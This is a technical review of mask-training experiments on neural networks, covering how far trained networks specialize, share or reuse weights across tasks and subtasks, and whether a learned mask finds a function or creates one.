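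Network size also affects how much weight sharing is found. Networks that are too small to learn their task well tend to share more weights, so Csordás and colleagues warn that a small network can give a false impression of why weights are shared. But using a large network favors finding separate weights for different functions, since it has plenty of room for them.

### Measuring overlap

Once each function has a mask, the researcher can count the weights they have in common. Csordás and colleagues used two measures:

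intersection over union (IoU) = weights in both masks / weights in at least one mask

intersection over minimum (IoMin) = weights in both masks / weights in the smaller mask

Suppose function A uses 100 weights, function B uses 380, and 80 of these weights are shared. Together they use 100 + 380 − 80 = 400 distinct weights, so the IoU is 80/400 = 0.20, while the IoMin is 80/100 = 0.80. B uses most of A's weights, although the low IoU alone suggests that the functions are mostly separate. Even if B used all of A's weights, the IoU would be only 100/380, or about 0.26, because B is so much larger.

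Neither number has an obvious standard for comparison. Two random masks that each keep 90% of a network's weights have an IoU of about 0.82, and two that each keep 5% have an IoU of about 0.03. It is also unclear how many weights two functions should share. Csordás and colleagues therefore relied mainly on accuracy. They ran each subnetwork alone on both tasks, then inverted the mask and tested the remaining weights.

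### Addition and multiplication

The first experiment tested for specialization. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply two two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result, so that 75 + 85 gives 60. Both operations used the same input and output neurons, which favors sharing weights between them, and two extra inputs told the network which operation to perform. They used an LSTM, which is a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores, and a feedforward network with five layers of 2,000 neurons each.

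After training, they learned one mask from addition problems and another from multiplication problems. The masks overlapped more in the input and output layers than in the layers between. The multiplication mask had 3.8 times as many weights as the addition mask, and this difference alone keeps the IoU low, as in the example above.

| Weights kept | Feedforward: addition | Feedforward: multiplication | LSTM: addition | LSTM: multiplication |
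|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Addition mask only | 100% | 0% | 100% | 3% |
| Everything except addition mask | 13% | 69% | 2% | 6% |
| Multiplication mask only | 1% | 100% | 2% | 100% |
| Everything except multiplication mask | 20% | 17% | 1% | 2% |

The weights each mask selects can perform that mask's operation but not the other. In the feedforward network, removing the addition weights harms addition more than multiplication, but removing the multiplication weights ruins both. In the LSTM, removing either set ruins both. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the networks tend somewhat to specialize, though perhaps not enough to stop new training on one operation from damaging the other.

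Each subnetwork's failure on the other operation is weaker evidence of specialization than it looks. When the feedforward network kept only its addition weights and received a multiplication problem, it tended to add the numbers. A mask trained only on addition problems doesn't need the weights that detect the instruction to multiply, so the penalty removes them. Two functions could share nearly all their weights and still produce this result if a few weights switch between them. The overlap of the masks and the effect of removing the weights they select are therefore better evidence of how separate the two operations are.

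### The same sum learned twice

The double-addition experiment tested whether networks would reuse one adder for two sums, *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*. Each pair of numbers had its own input and output neurons, and the networks again had to give only the last two digits of each sum. Both pairs used the same operation and range of numbers, so one adder could have served both. The table shows the accuracy remaining with each mask and each inverted mask.

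| Weights kept | Feedforward: *a* + *b* | Feedforward: *c* + *d* | LSTM: *a* + *b* | LSTM: *c* + *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* mask only | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Everything except *a* + *b* mask | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |
| *c* + *d* mask only | 1% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| Everything except *c* + *d* mask | 92% | 21% | 99% | 2% |

Guessing is correct 1% of the time. Removing the weights for either sum barely affects the other, which is a double dissociation between two instances of the same operation. The LSTM processes its input over several steps, so it could have used one adder twice. But it learned two separate adders, even when Csordás and colleagues gave it one pair at a time.

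Part of this result was guaranteed, however, because each pair has its own input and output neurons. The mask for *a* + *b* contains the only weights that bring in *a* and *b*, so removing them would destroy that sum even if both sums used the same adder in the hidden layers. To test for this, Csordás and colleagues inverted the masks only in the hidden layers and gave the input and output layers every weight that the full task needed. In the feedforward network, removing the hidden weights for *a* + *b* left 7% accuracy on that sum and 62% on the other. In the LSTM, the figures were 16% and 97%. The hidden layers are therefore largely separate too, though less so in the feedforward network.

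Csordás and colleagues could not explain the result of another variation. They again inverted the masks in the hidden layers, but left the input and output layers unmasked. The networks scored around 90% on both sums, including the one whose hidden weights had been removed. They suggest that the network contains several subnetworks that can each perform the sum. If so, the network has more duplication than the two masks reveal, and the extra subnetworks can take over when their connections to the input and output are intact.

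### Reuse when tasks arrive one after another

The case for reusing what a network has learned is stronger in permuted MNIST. All the tasks use the same handwritten digits, but each scrambles the pixels in its own fixed way. A network that has learned one task could keep all its later layers and change only the first to undo the new scramble.

Csordás and colleagues trained one network on 11 of these tasks in sequence. For each task they trained the weights and the mask together, then froze the weights in the mask and reset all the others to new starting values. They never froze the first layer and reset it for every task, so that it could learn the new scramble. The later layers could therefore in principle have shared 100% of their weights, but they shared less than 20% while the network had free weights. Sharing rose only when a layer ran out of free weights, which happened first in the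 small output layer.

The networks were capable of much more sharing than this. In a further run, weights from earlier tasks started with a probability of about 0.88 of being in the new mask, and unused weights with about 0.27, and sharing in the later layers increased significantly. The low figure in the main experiment therefore reflects how much the networks tended to share under one training procedure, which did not favor reusing weights. The penalty was the same for keeping an old weight as for keeping a new one, and only the new ones could still adapt to the task.

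### Weights for a single kind of image

Image classifiers seem likely to share more weights between classes, since wheels help to identify both cars and trucks. Csordás and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes. They trained one mask on all ten classes and ten more masks, each on the data with a different class removed. A mask trained without airplanes should remove the weights used only to recognize airplanes. They kept the output layer the same for every mask, so any damage had to come from the layers that detect features.

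In a simple convolutional network, accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60%, while the other classes lost little. The drops were smaller when the network had no dropout. In ResNet-110, a much deeper network, they reached almost 100% for some classes. Without the airplane weights, the network labeled airplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against a blue background. It also confused cats with dogs and trucks with cars.

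These numbers probably overstate how much of the network belongs to one class. During mask training, the error falls whenever the network assigns less probability to the missing class, because that class is never the right answer. Training therefore pushes toward deleting airplane detectors, including some that also help a little with ships. The experiment is good evidence that a small change to the feature detectors can disable one class and spare the rest, which would be difficult if all classes depended equally on the same weights. It doesn't establish that the deleted weights did nothing else in the intact network.

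### Why networks might specialize without reuse

Csordás and colleagues conclude from these experiments that typical networks specialize without reuse. They argue that weight sharing depends mostly on whether functions have the same inputs and outputs, and hardly at all on whether the functions are similar. Addition and multiplication, which used the same inputs and outputs, shared weights at both ends of the network. The two identical sums, which had separate inputs and outputs, shared very few. Their tests on sequence tasks, including commands and school mathematics, support the same conclusion.

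Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is difficult because it requires routes that deliver data from different places in the same form, and such routes are hard to learn. Suppose a network has an adder for *a* and *b*. To use it for *c* and *d*, earlier weights must carry those numbers to the same neurons in the same format, and later weights must send the result to a different output. A programmer would write the routing and the addition as separate instructions. In an ordinary network, the same kind of weights must do both, and a weight that moves a number usually also changes how the network represents it.

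They doubt that attention, the mechanism transformers use to move information between positions in a sequence, is enough to solve this problem. A transformer could use one multiplier for both products in *a* × *b* + *c* × *d*, because a layer applies the same weights at every position. It could not do so for *a* × *b* × *c*, because the second multiplication depends on the result of the first and must take place in a later layer, which has different weights. Attention also moves whole vectors of activations and cannot rearrange the items inside a vector.

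The experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't rule out others. Csordás and colleagues checked whether a shared adder was possible by copying one pair's input and output weights to the other, and found that the hidden layers could serve both pairs. So the network can represent the shared solution, but training doesn't reach it. Difficulty with routing is one possible reason. Another is that ordinary training doesn't penalize a second adder. Both adders start from random weights, training improves both, and a large network has room for them.

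One could test these explanations by shrinking the network until two adders no longer fit. If routing is the obstacle, accuracy should fall, but if the network duplicates the adder only because it has room, it should start to share. The existing results somewhat favor the second explanation. Sharing on permuted MNIST rose when space ran out or when the starting probabilities favored it. In the addition and multiplication experiment, sharing changed with network size, and the main results came from a network far larger than the task required, since one with hidden layers of 400, 400 and 200 neurons could also solve it. But permuted MNIST with a resettable first layer makes routing unusually easy, so routing may still be the main obstacle elsewhere.

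The safest conclusion is therefore that ordinary training does not by itself merge two copies of a computation when their data arrive by separate routes and the network has space for both. This is narrower than the claim that neural networks do not reuse functions. By the reasoning of Csordás and colleagues, large language models should share more, at least near the input and output, because all their text enters and leaves through the same layers and they must fit a vast number of skills into a limited number of weights.

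### Shared inputs or similar functions

In later experiments, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026, *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*) trained small networks to compute five functions of the same two numbers, with separate outputs: *a* + *b*, *ab*, *a*², *b*² and *a*(*a* + *b*). Instead of learning masks, they silenced each weight in turn and kept those that mattered most for each function. Weights in early layers tended to serve several functions, and weights in later layers fewer, as we would expect if sharing follows the layout of inputs and outputs.

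They also found that penalizing the size of the weights during training made the difference much sharper. Their specialization score is higher when a weight's importance is concentrated on a single function. In the third hidden layer, the median score was 0.277 without the penalty and 0.883 with a strong one, while the first layer remained weakly specialized. Specialization thus depends partly on how a network is trained, and results from networks trained without such a penalty may not carry over to networks trained with one.

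*Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (Liu, Laux and colleagues, 2026) applies nearly the original method to networks that control a simulated vehicle. The network had to steer toward a particular target, such as a crab or an octopus, specified by inputs called context variables. Liu and colleagues trained a mask for each target, both in this simulator and in a simpler grid world. Among the weights still in use, 98% in the underwater network and 97% in the grid-world network belonged to every mask. Only about 1.5% were specific to one task, and more than 80% of those connected the context variables to the first hidden layer.

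The task-specific weights mostly switched the network between tasks. In the grid world, each subnetwork still generally did best on its own task, even though the tasks had nearly everything in common. A subnetwork's poor performance on other tasks is therefore weak evidence that the tasks rely on separate mechanisms.

But the figure of 97 or 98% is probably too high. The masks removed only about 13% of the weights in the grid-world network and 33% in the underwater one, whereas masks for single functions often remove far more. If the penalty in mask training is too weak, useless weights stay in every mask and count as shared. Liu and colleagues argue that training would have deleted the shared weights if they were redundant, but this is true only if the penalty was strong enough. The underwater network had also learned its tasks poorly and performed about equally on all of them, so it provides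 little basis for distinguishing the tasks.

In language models, similar tasks do seem to share more of the network than dissimilar ones. *Less is MoE* (2026), a paper on pruning such models, compares the internal dimensions that a model retains for different benchmarks. The overlap is 66.5% for two coding benchmarks, 65.3% for two in mathematics and 69.6% for two in Chinese, against 53.6 to 64.0% for all other pairs. Han and colleagues likewise found more shared neurons among tasks from the same cognitive domain. *Double-Scoring* (2026) uses the phrase "similar tasks, similar masks" for the same tendency in masks trained on a single fixed network.

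This appears to contradict the claim that similarity hardly matters, but two coding benchmarks share more than the skill they test. Their inputs and outputs are also alike, because the questions use the same vocabulary and the answers take the same form. To tell whether the shared skill or the shared format explains the result, researchers would need tasks that require the same skill in different formats, or different skills in the same format.

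### Masks on larger models

Researchers who applied the method to transformers changed many of its details. *Break It Down* (2023) replaces the random draws with continuous sparsification, which gives each weight a mask value of σ(*βs*), where *s* is now an adjustable number and *β* increases during training. At first the values vary smoothly between 0 and 1. As *β* grows, they approach 0 if *s* is negative and 1 if it is positive, so the mask gradually becomes binary. *Break It Down* cites evidence that this yields smaller and better-performing subnetworks than random sampling. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) uses the same technique on transformer language models.

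*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) learns which nodes of a model to keep instead of which weights, and obtains extremely small circuits. A mask over nodes or weights can only switch existing parts on or off. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) objects that this favors functions that align with individual neurons or weights, although training may not favor them. A mask would work poorly on the earlier example, where one neuron carries *a* + *b* and another carries *a* − *b*.

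Csordás and colleagues used the inverted mask as a test after training. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) made a more consequential change in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* by building it into the training of their method, DiscoGP, which masks both the weights of a language model and the connections between its components. DiscoGP uses the same Gumbel-sigmoid and straight-through formulas but minimizes a sum of three terms. The first is small when the subnetwork gives the same answers as the full model, the second when the rest of the model does no better than guessing, and the third when the subnetwork is small.

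This solves a problem with redundant copies. If a model has two copies of an adder, an ordinary mask can keep one and delete the other. DiscoGP has to include both, because otherwise the rest of the model could still add. However, failure after removal is no longer an independent finding, since the method searched for weights whose removal causes it. The whole model may need some of those weights, and ruling that out requires a separate test on other tasks.

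In *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) applied DiscoGP to HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0, two large models that convert speech into internal representations. The full HuBERT model with a small trained classifier was 79.8% accurate at identifying which of 15 vowels a speaker had pronounced in new recordings. A subnetwork with 7.6% of the weights and 3.3% of the connections reached 89.2%. Since it beat the full model, mask training must have improved the computation as well as located it. Wei and colleagues also masked a HuBERT model whose weights were random, and it reached 77.3%. They attribute the gap between the two masked models to what HuBERT had learned, which seems reasonable, but most of the accuracy was available without any learned weights.

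*The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a weight mask to improve a language model after its initial training. It trains one logit per weight, without random noise. Training a mask can therefore either inspect a model or change it, depending on how far the target task is from what the model already does.

The closest counterpart to double addition in large language models is in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, by Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026). They asked whether a model uses the same parts to recall a fact when the question's format changes, for example from an open question about the capital of France to a multiple-choice one. They studied four models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and trained a mask over neurons and attention heads for each combination of fact and question format. The training error was lower when removing the selected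 parts damaged recall of that fact in that format but left other facts and formats unaffected, and when those parts' activations could restore the answer after the country's name was removed from the prompt.

Elhelo and colleagues found such masks for every model and dataset. In a representative case, on the official languages of countries in a 7-billion-parameter model, removing the selected parts reduced accuracy on the targeted combinations by 29 to 89%. Accuracy on the same facts in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by no more than 8%. They had forced the masks for different formats to be disjoint, but the masks remained almost disjoint without that requirement.

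The masks are good evidence that each format depends on some parts of its own, but they don't show whether the formats also rely on a common store. The model may store the same knowledge several times, as with the two adders. It could also keep each fact in one place and read it out through separate connections for each format, and cutting one of those connections would produce the same pattern of damage. The search excluded shared parts because removing a part that serves several formats would harm all of them and increase the training error.

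Elhelo and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on masks. They followed a different 7-billion-parameter model through its training and recorded when it could first recall each fact in each format. If all formats used one store, a fact the model could already recall in one format should have been available in any other format it had mastered. In 47.9% of the cases they could test, it was not. A common store with format-specific connections could still explain this if the model has to learn the connections fact by fact. The model would then be reusing the fact but not the route to it, and Csordás and colleagues expected networks to have trouble with such routing.

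## Mask experiments on tasks made of subtasks

The two sums in the double-addition experiment were unrelated, but in many tasks the network has to combine the results of several subtasks. To carry out the command "jump twice", for example, it needs both the meaning of "jump" and the effect of "twice". It could compute these in separate parts and combine them, or learn a separate response to each combination of words.

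### Commands missing from the mask's training data

Csordás and colleagues found evidence of separate responses in SCAN, a dataset of commands that a network must translate into moves, so that "jump twice" becomes "JUMP JUMP". SCAN comes with several ways of splitting the commands into training and test data. The "simple" split is random. In the "length" split, the test commands are longer than the training commands. In an "add primitive" split, one command such as "jump" appears in training only on its own, and every test command combines it with other words.

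Ordinary networks generalize poorly when the test commands differ systematically from the training commands. Csordás and colleagues consider two explanations. The network may have learned the right rules but had too little evidence that "jump" behaves like "walk", or it may have learned to recognize patterns that indicate when to output each move, without learning any reusable rules.

To separate the explanations, they trained an LSTM and a transformer on the simple split, which has many examples of "jump" combined with other words. They then froze the weights and trained a mask on the restricted training data of another split. They argue that these data still involve every rule, since "jump" requires knowing what the word means and "walk twice" requires repetition. If the network used general rules, the mask should keep them, and the masked network should still carry out "jump twice".

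Accuracy on the held-out commands fell sharply in both networks. The networks had already learned the combinations with "jump" before masking, so too little evidence about the word can't fully explain the drop. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the networks used weights specific to certain combinations. In the LSTM's output layer, the mask had removed almost half the weights leading to JUMP. From this they infer that the network detects patterns of cases in which it should output JUMP, and that the last layer combines these patterns.

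A similar test used the Mathematics Dataset, a collection of school problems written as text. Separate transformers were trained on five kinds of problem, including differentiation, sorting and linear equations, using easy, medium and hard examples. A mask trained only on the easy examples did consistently worse on hard ones than a mask trained on all three levels, although the same rules apply at every level. The size of the drop is difficult to interpret because the hard set includes some easy problems. If these made up 30% of the set, a network that solved only those would still score 30%.

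### From missing weights to pattern matching

It is doubtful that these drops show pattern matching, because a rule may need weights that the restricted data never use. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights that repeat any move, plus ten weights for each verb that carry its move to them. If "jump" appears only on its own in the restricted data, the mask keeps the 1,000 weights, which "walk twice" needs, but deletes the ten that connect "jump" to them. Accuracy on "jump twice" then falls to zero, although the intact network repeats every verb in the same way. Csordás and colleagues could reply that a fully general solution wouldn't need a separate connection for each verb, but the drop in accuracy doesn't distinguish this limitation in routing from memorization of each combination.

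Mask training is also biased against the held-out combinations, as it was against the missing class of images. In the restricted data, JUMP is never a correct output for a command longer than one word, so the training objective rewards deleting weights that favor JUMP in longer commands. This could explain part of the loss in the output layer.

Redundancy can have a similar effect. When Csordás and colleagues represented each word with a long vector, so many sets of input weights were interchangeable that no particular set had a high probability of being kept. The final threshold then deleted the whole input layer, even though the network needed it. They solved this by using shorter vectors, but a milder version of the problem could remain elsewhere in the network.

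A useful control would apply the same procedure to a network built by hand to follow the rules. If that network's accuracy on the held-out commands also collapsed, the collapse in the trained network would not be evidence of pattern matching.

Even without that control, the results support the weaker conclusion that the surviving weights carried over to new combinations to some extent, because the masked networks handled the held-out commands significantly better than networks trained from the start on only the restricted data. The networks probably had some weights that were useful across combinations and others that mattered only for particular ones. The balance may also depend on training. *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (2025) cites work by Wang and E that identifies the size of the initial weights as a critical factor in whether a model memorizes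 or reasons by rules.

### Subtasks inside one compound task

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick looked for separate parts within a single compound task. They trained a network to pick the odd one out of four images. In one version, three of the images contain a shape that is both inside another shape and touching it, and the fourth breaks this rule. The network converts each image into a list of numbers and chooses the image whose list is least similar to the others. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. Two other versions each pair one of these conditions with a requirement on the number of shapes.

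The language tasks use sentences instead of images. In one, three sentences have a singular subject and a singular verb, while the fourth has a mismatch, as in "the picture by the ministers interest people". The subtasks are to identify whether the subject is singular and whether the verb is singular. The other task concerns reflexive pronouns, such as "himself" or "themselves", and the nouns they refer to. Both tasks also have plural versions.

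A network could solve the image task with separate detectors for "inside" and "contact", or with a single template for the whole combination. To look for an "inside" detector, Lepori and colleagues trained a mask on puzzles where only that condition identifies the odd image. They then tested the subnetwork on two sets of puzzles. In both sets, three images satisfy both conditions, but the fourth fails only on "inside" in one set and only on "contact" in the other. They also tested the rest of the network after removing the subnetwork. If the detectors are separate, then

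accuracy of the subnetwork on "inside" puzzles − its accuracy on "contact" puzzles > 0,

accuracy of the rest on "inside" puzzles − its accuracy on "contact" puzzles < 0.

For example, the subnetwork might score 95% and 30%, a difference of +65 points, while the rest of the network scores 35% and 90%, a difference of −55 points. With a single template, both differences should be about zero.

They trained the masks by continuous sparsification, in which each weight's mask value σ(*βs*) becomes nearly binary as *β* grows. Training minimizes

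error on the subtask + *λ* × (sum of all the mask values).

Here *λ* sets the strength of the penalty, like *α* in the earlier method. When *β* is 1, *s* = 0.05 gives a mask value of 0.51 and *s* = −0.05 gives 0.49, so a small change in *s* can still switch a weight between being kept and being removed. When *β* reaches its maximum of 200, the same values of *s* give 0.99995 and 0.00005, and the choice is practically final.

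Lepori and colleagues applied the method to two image networks, ResNet50 and the larger Wide ResNet50, and to BERT-Small, a transformer language model with four layers. In every model, the subnetwork found for each subtask did significantly better on that subtask than on the other. This is weak evidence on its own, because masks trained on networks with random weights can produce the same pattern. The effect of removing the subnetwork is more informative, and was statistically significant for half of the 16 combinations of model and subtask.

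| Model | Compound task | Subtasks with a significant selective effect after removal |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Inside and contact | Neither |
| ResNet50 | Inside and number | Both |
| ResNet50 | Number and contact | Contact |
| Wide ResNet50 | Inside and contact | Contact |
| Wide ResNet50 | Inside and number | Neither |
| Wide ResNet50 | Number and contact | Contact |
| BERT-Small | Subject and verb | Subject |
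| BERT-Small | Pronoun and noun | Both |

Lepori and colleagues say their Wide ResNet50 results largely reproduce those for ResNet50. But the clearest case in ResNet50, "inside and number", was not statistically significant in the larger network. They trained only three networks per architecture and task, so the significance levels are rough, and a non-significant result may just reflect the small sample.

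In ResNet50 trained on the number-and-contact task, removing the "contact" subnetwork had a strong selective effect, but removing the "number" subnetwork did not. Lepori and colleagues suggest that the network handles contact in a small modular subnetwork and number more diffusely. But in two of the three networks, the contact masks kept 31 to 42% of the weights they covered, whereas the number masks kept at most 2.5%. Removing so few weights may have left the network with other ways to handle number. A difference near zero between the subtasks is also ambiguous, since the removal may have spared both or ruined both.

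The search for masks also favored modular results. For each network and subtask, Lepori and colleagues tried 24 combinations of settings, including which layers to mask. Among the combinations that produced an accurate subnetwork, they chose the one whose subnetwork caused the most selective damage when removed. They chose on separate validation data, so the selection doesn't invalidate the test scores. But the results describe the most separable division the search found, and other masks that perform the subtask equally well might show less separation.

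Results from one ResNet50 trained on "inside and number" suggest that quite different sets of weights can perform the same subtask. Three masks were trained for each subtask. The three "number" masks had an overlap (IoU) of only 0.13 to 0.52, while the three "inside" masks were nearly identical, with an overlap of at least 0.96 in every layer. The weights common to all three "inside" masks overlapped little with those common to all three "number" masks, at 0.03 to 0.32. This is some evidence that the network separates the two subtasks, but the instability of the "number" masks makes it less convincing.

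Lepori and colleagues excluded a third image model, a vision transformer, because it did not reach their standard of 90% accuracy on any compound task. Its best scores were 86% on number and contact, 54% on inside and number, and 46% on inside and contact. The study's only evidence from transformers therefore comes from a small language model.

Pretraining on a general task before the compound one made BERT-Small's subnetworks more consistently modular. It also made some of them much smaller, with the masks for singular verbs shrinking from 1–3.4 million weights to 17,000–65,000. ResNet50 showed no clear benefit, but this may be due to the kind of pretraining rather than a difference between language and vision. BERT-Small started from publicly available language-model weights, whereas ResNet50 was pretrained only on images from the three compound tasks. Two of the three pretrained language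 models failed to learn the singular pronoun task, scoring about 65%, so the comparison on that task uses only one pretrained model.

### Why the two studies are compatible

Csordás and colleagues tested whether the weights needed for some combinations also suffice for others. Lepori and colleagues tested whether the weights for one subtask are separate from those for another within the same combination. A network can have separate weights for each subtask within a combination and still need additional weights for other combinations.

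Suppose one network learns both "inside and contact" and "inside and number". It might develop two "inside" detectors, one for each task, just as the double-addition networks developed two adders. Within either task, the "inside" detector could be separate from the detector for the other subtask, so the network would pass the test of Lepori and colleagues. But a mask trained on the first task would keep only the first "inside" detector, and the masked network would fail on the second task, so the original network would have specialization and composition without reuse. Because each network in *Break It Down* learned only one compound task, the study couldn't reveal such duplication.

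Lepori and colleagues point out that the SCAN experiments did not look for a subnetwork that performs a subtask, such as a general "repeat" operation. A network that fails to generalize across combinations may still contain one. A more direct test of reuse would be to train one network on several compound tasks that share a subtask, learn a mask for that subtask on one of the tasks, then remove those weights and test the network on the other tasks.

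### Circuits for editing strings

Mondorf, Wold and Plank moved closer to this test in *Circuit Compositions*. They trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters to perform ten operations on strings of symbols and to apply several in sequence. Six of the operations take a single string:

| Operation | Result for A B C D |
|---|---|
| Copy | A B C D |
| Echo | A B C D D |
| Repeat | A B C D A B C D |
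| Reverse | D C B A |
| Swap | D B C A |
| Shift | B C D A |

For each operation, they learned a mask by continuous sparsification. Their masks select activations instead of weights and replace each deselected activation with its average over examples of that operation. To check the method, they compiled four short programs into transformer weights, so they knew which neurons performed the computation. The masks recovered all of these neurons. Five masks for one operation, trained with different random seeds, were also identical, unlike the "number" masks in ResNet50.

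Each circuit closely matched the full model on its own operation. The echo, repeat and swap circuits could also copy (the repeat circuit with 90% accuracy), but the copy circuit could not perform their operations. The copy circuit was the smallest of the ten, and the others contained most of it. We'd expect this if the network reused a copying mechanism inside more complex operations.

Circuits can also appear to share a function because their tasks have overlapping answers. Swap changes only the first and last symbols, so a circuit that just copies gets most positions right. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the full model, the copy circuit scored 0.64 for swap over the whole output, but only 0.01 at the positions where copying and swapping give different answers. Having parts in common also didn't guarantee that circuits could perform each other's operations. The circuits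 for reverse, swap and shift overlapped more than most, with IoUs of 0.36 to 0.42, but were worse than other circuits at one another's operations.

Mondorf and colleagues then combined pairs of circuits by keeping every activation that either one includes. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit can echo alone, but the combined circuit echoed with 78% accuracy. Mondorf and colleagues take this as evidence of some modularity. However, the full model can echo almost perfectly, and combining two circuits restores more of the full model, so the two circuits together may just happen to include enough of the echo circuit. A good control would be to add randomly chosen activations to the repeat circuit, as many as the reverse circuit adds.

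Combining circuits could also destroy an ability. The echo circuit alone was correct on 93% of echo problems, but when combined with the reverse circuit it was correct on only 6%. If the circuits were independent modules, adding one should not disable the other. Even then, the combined circuit might need a way to choose between the two operations, which is again a routing problem.

The replacement values may also affect these results. A deselected activation in the copy circuit is always set to its average value from copying, even when the input specifies a swap. Those fixed values could cause the rest of the model to copy. When Mondorf and colleagues used zeros instead of averages, they found substantially different circuits for the single-string operations, and the patterns of shared ability no longer appeared. They acknowledge that a circuit's behavior depends on what it excludes as well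 as what it includes.

### Shared components in language models

Studies of larger language models often report that different tasks share components. An early example is *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), which compared the circuits GPT-2 Medium uses to identify who receives something in a sentence and to name the color of one object from a list. The circuits shared about 78% of their attention heads. Interventions on the model also indicated that the two circuits followed largely the same process, which is stronger evidence of reuse than overlap alone.

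High overlap may only mean that the shared components are needed for almost everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks that ranged from addition to multiple-choice exam questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10% of components that they estimated mattered most. The task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of the examples. They then compared the damage to a task from removing its own circuit with the average damage from removing another task's circuit.

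When the components were attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, the difference was only 0.7 percentage points with one method of estimating importance and 5.4 with another. With the first method, circuits for different tasks had an average intersection over union (IoU) of 0.56. When Li and Subramani applied both methods to the same task, the two circuits had an IoU of 0.23, so the choice of method could affect a circuit more than the choice of task.

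Individual neurons, unlike whole blocks, showed specialization. Removing a task's own neurons hurt performance on that task far more than removing another task's neurons, but the neurons that recurred across examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. Whole blocks may therefore be too coarse to reveal specialization, since one block can contain separate neurons for several tasks. If so, two tasks can use the same block without sharing a function, just as they can use the same neuron when it only passes a signal along.

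Comparing related tasks with unrelated ones can help to distinguish components reused for a specific purpose from components that are important for many tasks. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the circuits for any two text-grading tasks share about half or more of their components in Gemma-3-12B. All of these tasks involve grading, so the overlap doesn't establish that the shared components are specific to grading. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) includes unrelated tasks in its comparison of a particular class of attention heads. On average, two styles of prompt for the same task share 73% of the task's heads in this class, whereas unrelated tasks often use different heads. The outputs also match across prompt styles for the same task, which is better evidence of a shared function than overlap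 alone. When different tasks share a head, it often produces different outputs for each.

Even a successful transfer can leave it unclear what function the two tasks share. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), attention heads selected on a symbolic task also affected a version of the task in ordinary language. Both versions required a yes-or-no answer, so the heads might combine evidence in both tasks or merely help to produce the answer. The overlap between coding benchmarks could likewise reflect either a shared skill or a shared format.

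## Whether a mask finds a function or creates one

Choosing which weights to keep is itself a form of training. Mask training leaves every weight at its old value, but it uses examples of the target task to pick one network from an enormous number of possible ones. When a masked network performs a function, that function may therefore come from the search, and the original network may never have used those weights as a unit.

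### Masks over random weights

The best evidence for this objection comes from untrained networks. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, began by studying "lottery tickets", small subnetworks that learn unusually well on their own. To find one, a researcher trains a network, removes the weights that end up smallest, resets the others to their random starting values and trains again. Zhou and colleagues found that the retrained networks did significantly better with the removed weights fixed at zero than with them fixed at their starting values.

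They proposed that this procedure mostly deletes weights that training was already moving toward zero, so deletion continues what training began. To test this, they set a weight to zero only if it had moved toward zero, and otherwise left it at its starting value. This worked about as well as the usual procedure, and better when they removed many weights. Reversing this rule worked worse than zeroing weights at random. They concluded that "masking is training".

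If a mask can create a function, masking should work without any other training. An untrained network classifies MNIST digits with about 10% accuracy. Zhou and colleagues trained a copy of the network, noted which weights ended up largest, and kept only those connections in the untrained original. Its accuracy rose to nearly 40%. Keeping only the large weights whose sign had not changed during training raised it to about 80%.

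They then trained masks directly on random weights, with an adjustable probability for each weight, much as Csordás and colleagues later did on trained weights. The masked networks reached 95.3% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 98.0% when they also gave all the weights in a layer the same size, kept their random signs, and scaled them up to compensate for the deleted weights. Training the weights in the ordinary way gave 97.7%.

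Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended this to ImageNet. Their method gives each weight a score and keeps a fixed percentage of each layer's weights, those with the highest scores. After each batch of examples, the score changes by

−(learning rate) × *g* × *z* × *w*,

where *w* is the fixed weight, *z* is the activation it carries, and *g* is the slope of the error with respect to the receiving neuron's input. Ordinary training changes the weight itself by −(learning rate) × *g* × *z*. So the two procedures use the same error signal, and mask training simply multiplies it by the weight. The same is true of the masks in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, apart from a further factor for the slope of the sigmoid, because the network there runs with *w* × *b* in place of *w*.

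| Network and task | Random weights with a trained mask | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| Six convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 76.5% | 78.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 68.6% | 76.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50, ImageNet | 73.3% | 78.1% |

The last masked network keeps 30% of its weights, or 20.6 million, and matches a fully trained ResNet-34, which has 21.8 million. On ImageNet the masked networks still fall well short of the same architectures with trained weights, but they perform too well for this to be an accident of the starting values. As Zhou and colleagues point out, one could store such a network as its mask and a random seed, so everything specific to the task is in the mask.

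The same random weights can do different jobs depending on the mask. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, built a translation model whose layers all used the same random weight matrix, each with a different mask. It scored 29.45 on a German–English benchmark by BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. With word representations from a trained model, the score rose to 34.14, 98% of what a small trained transformer achieved.

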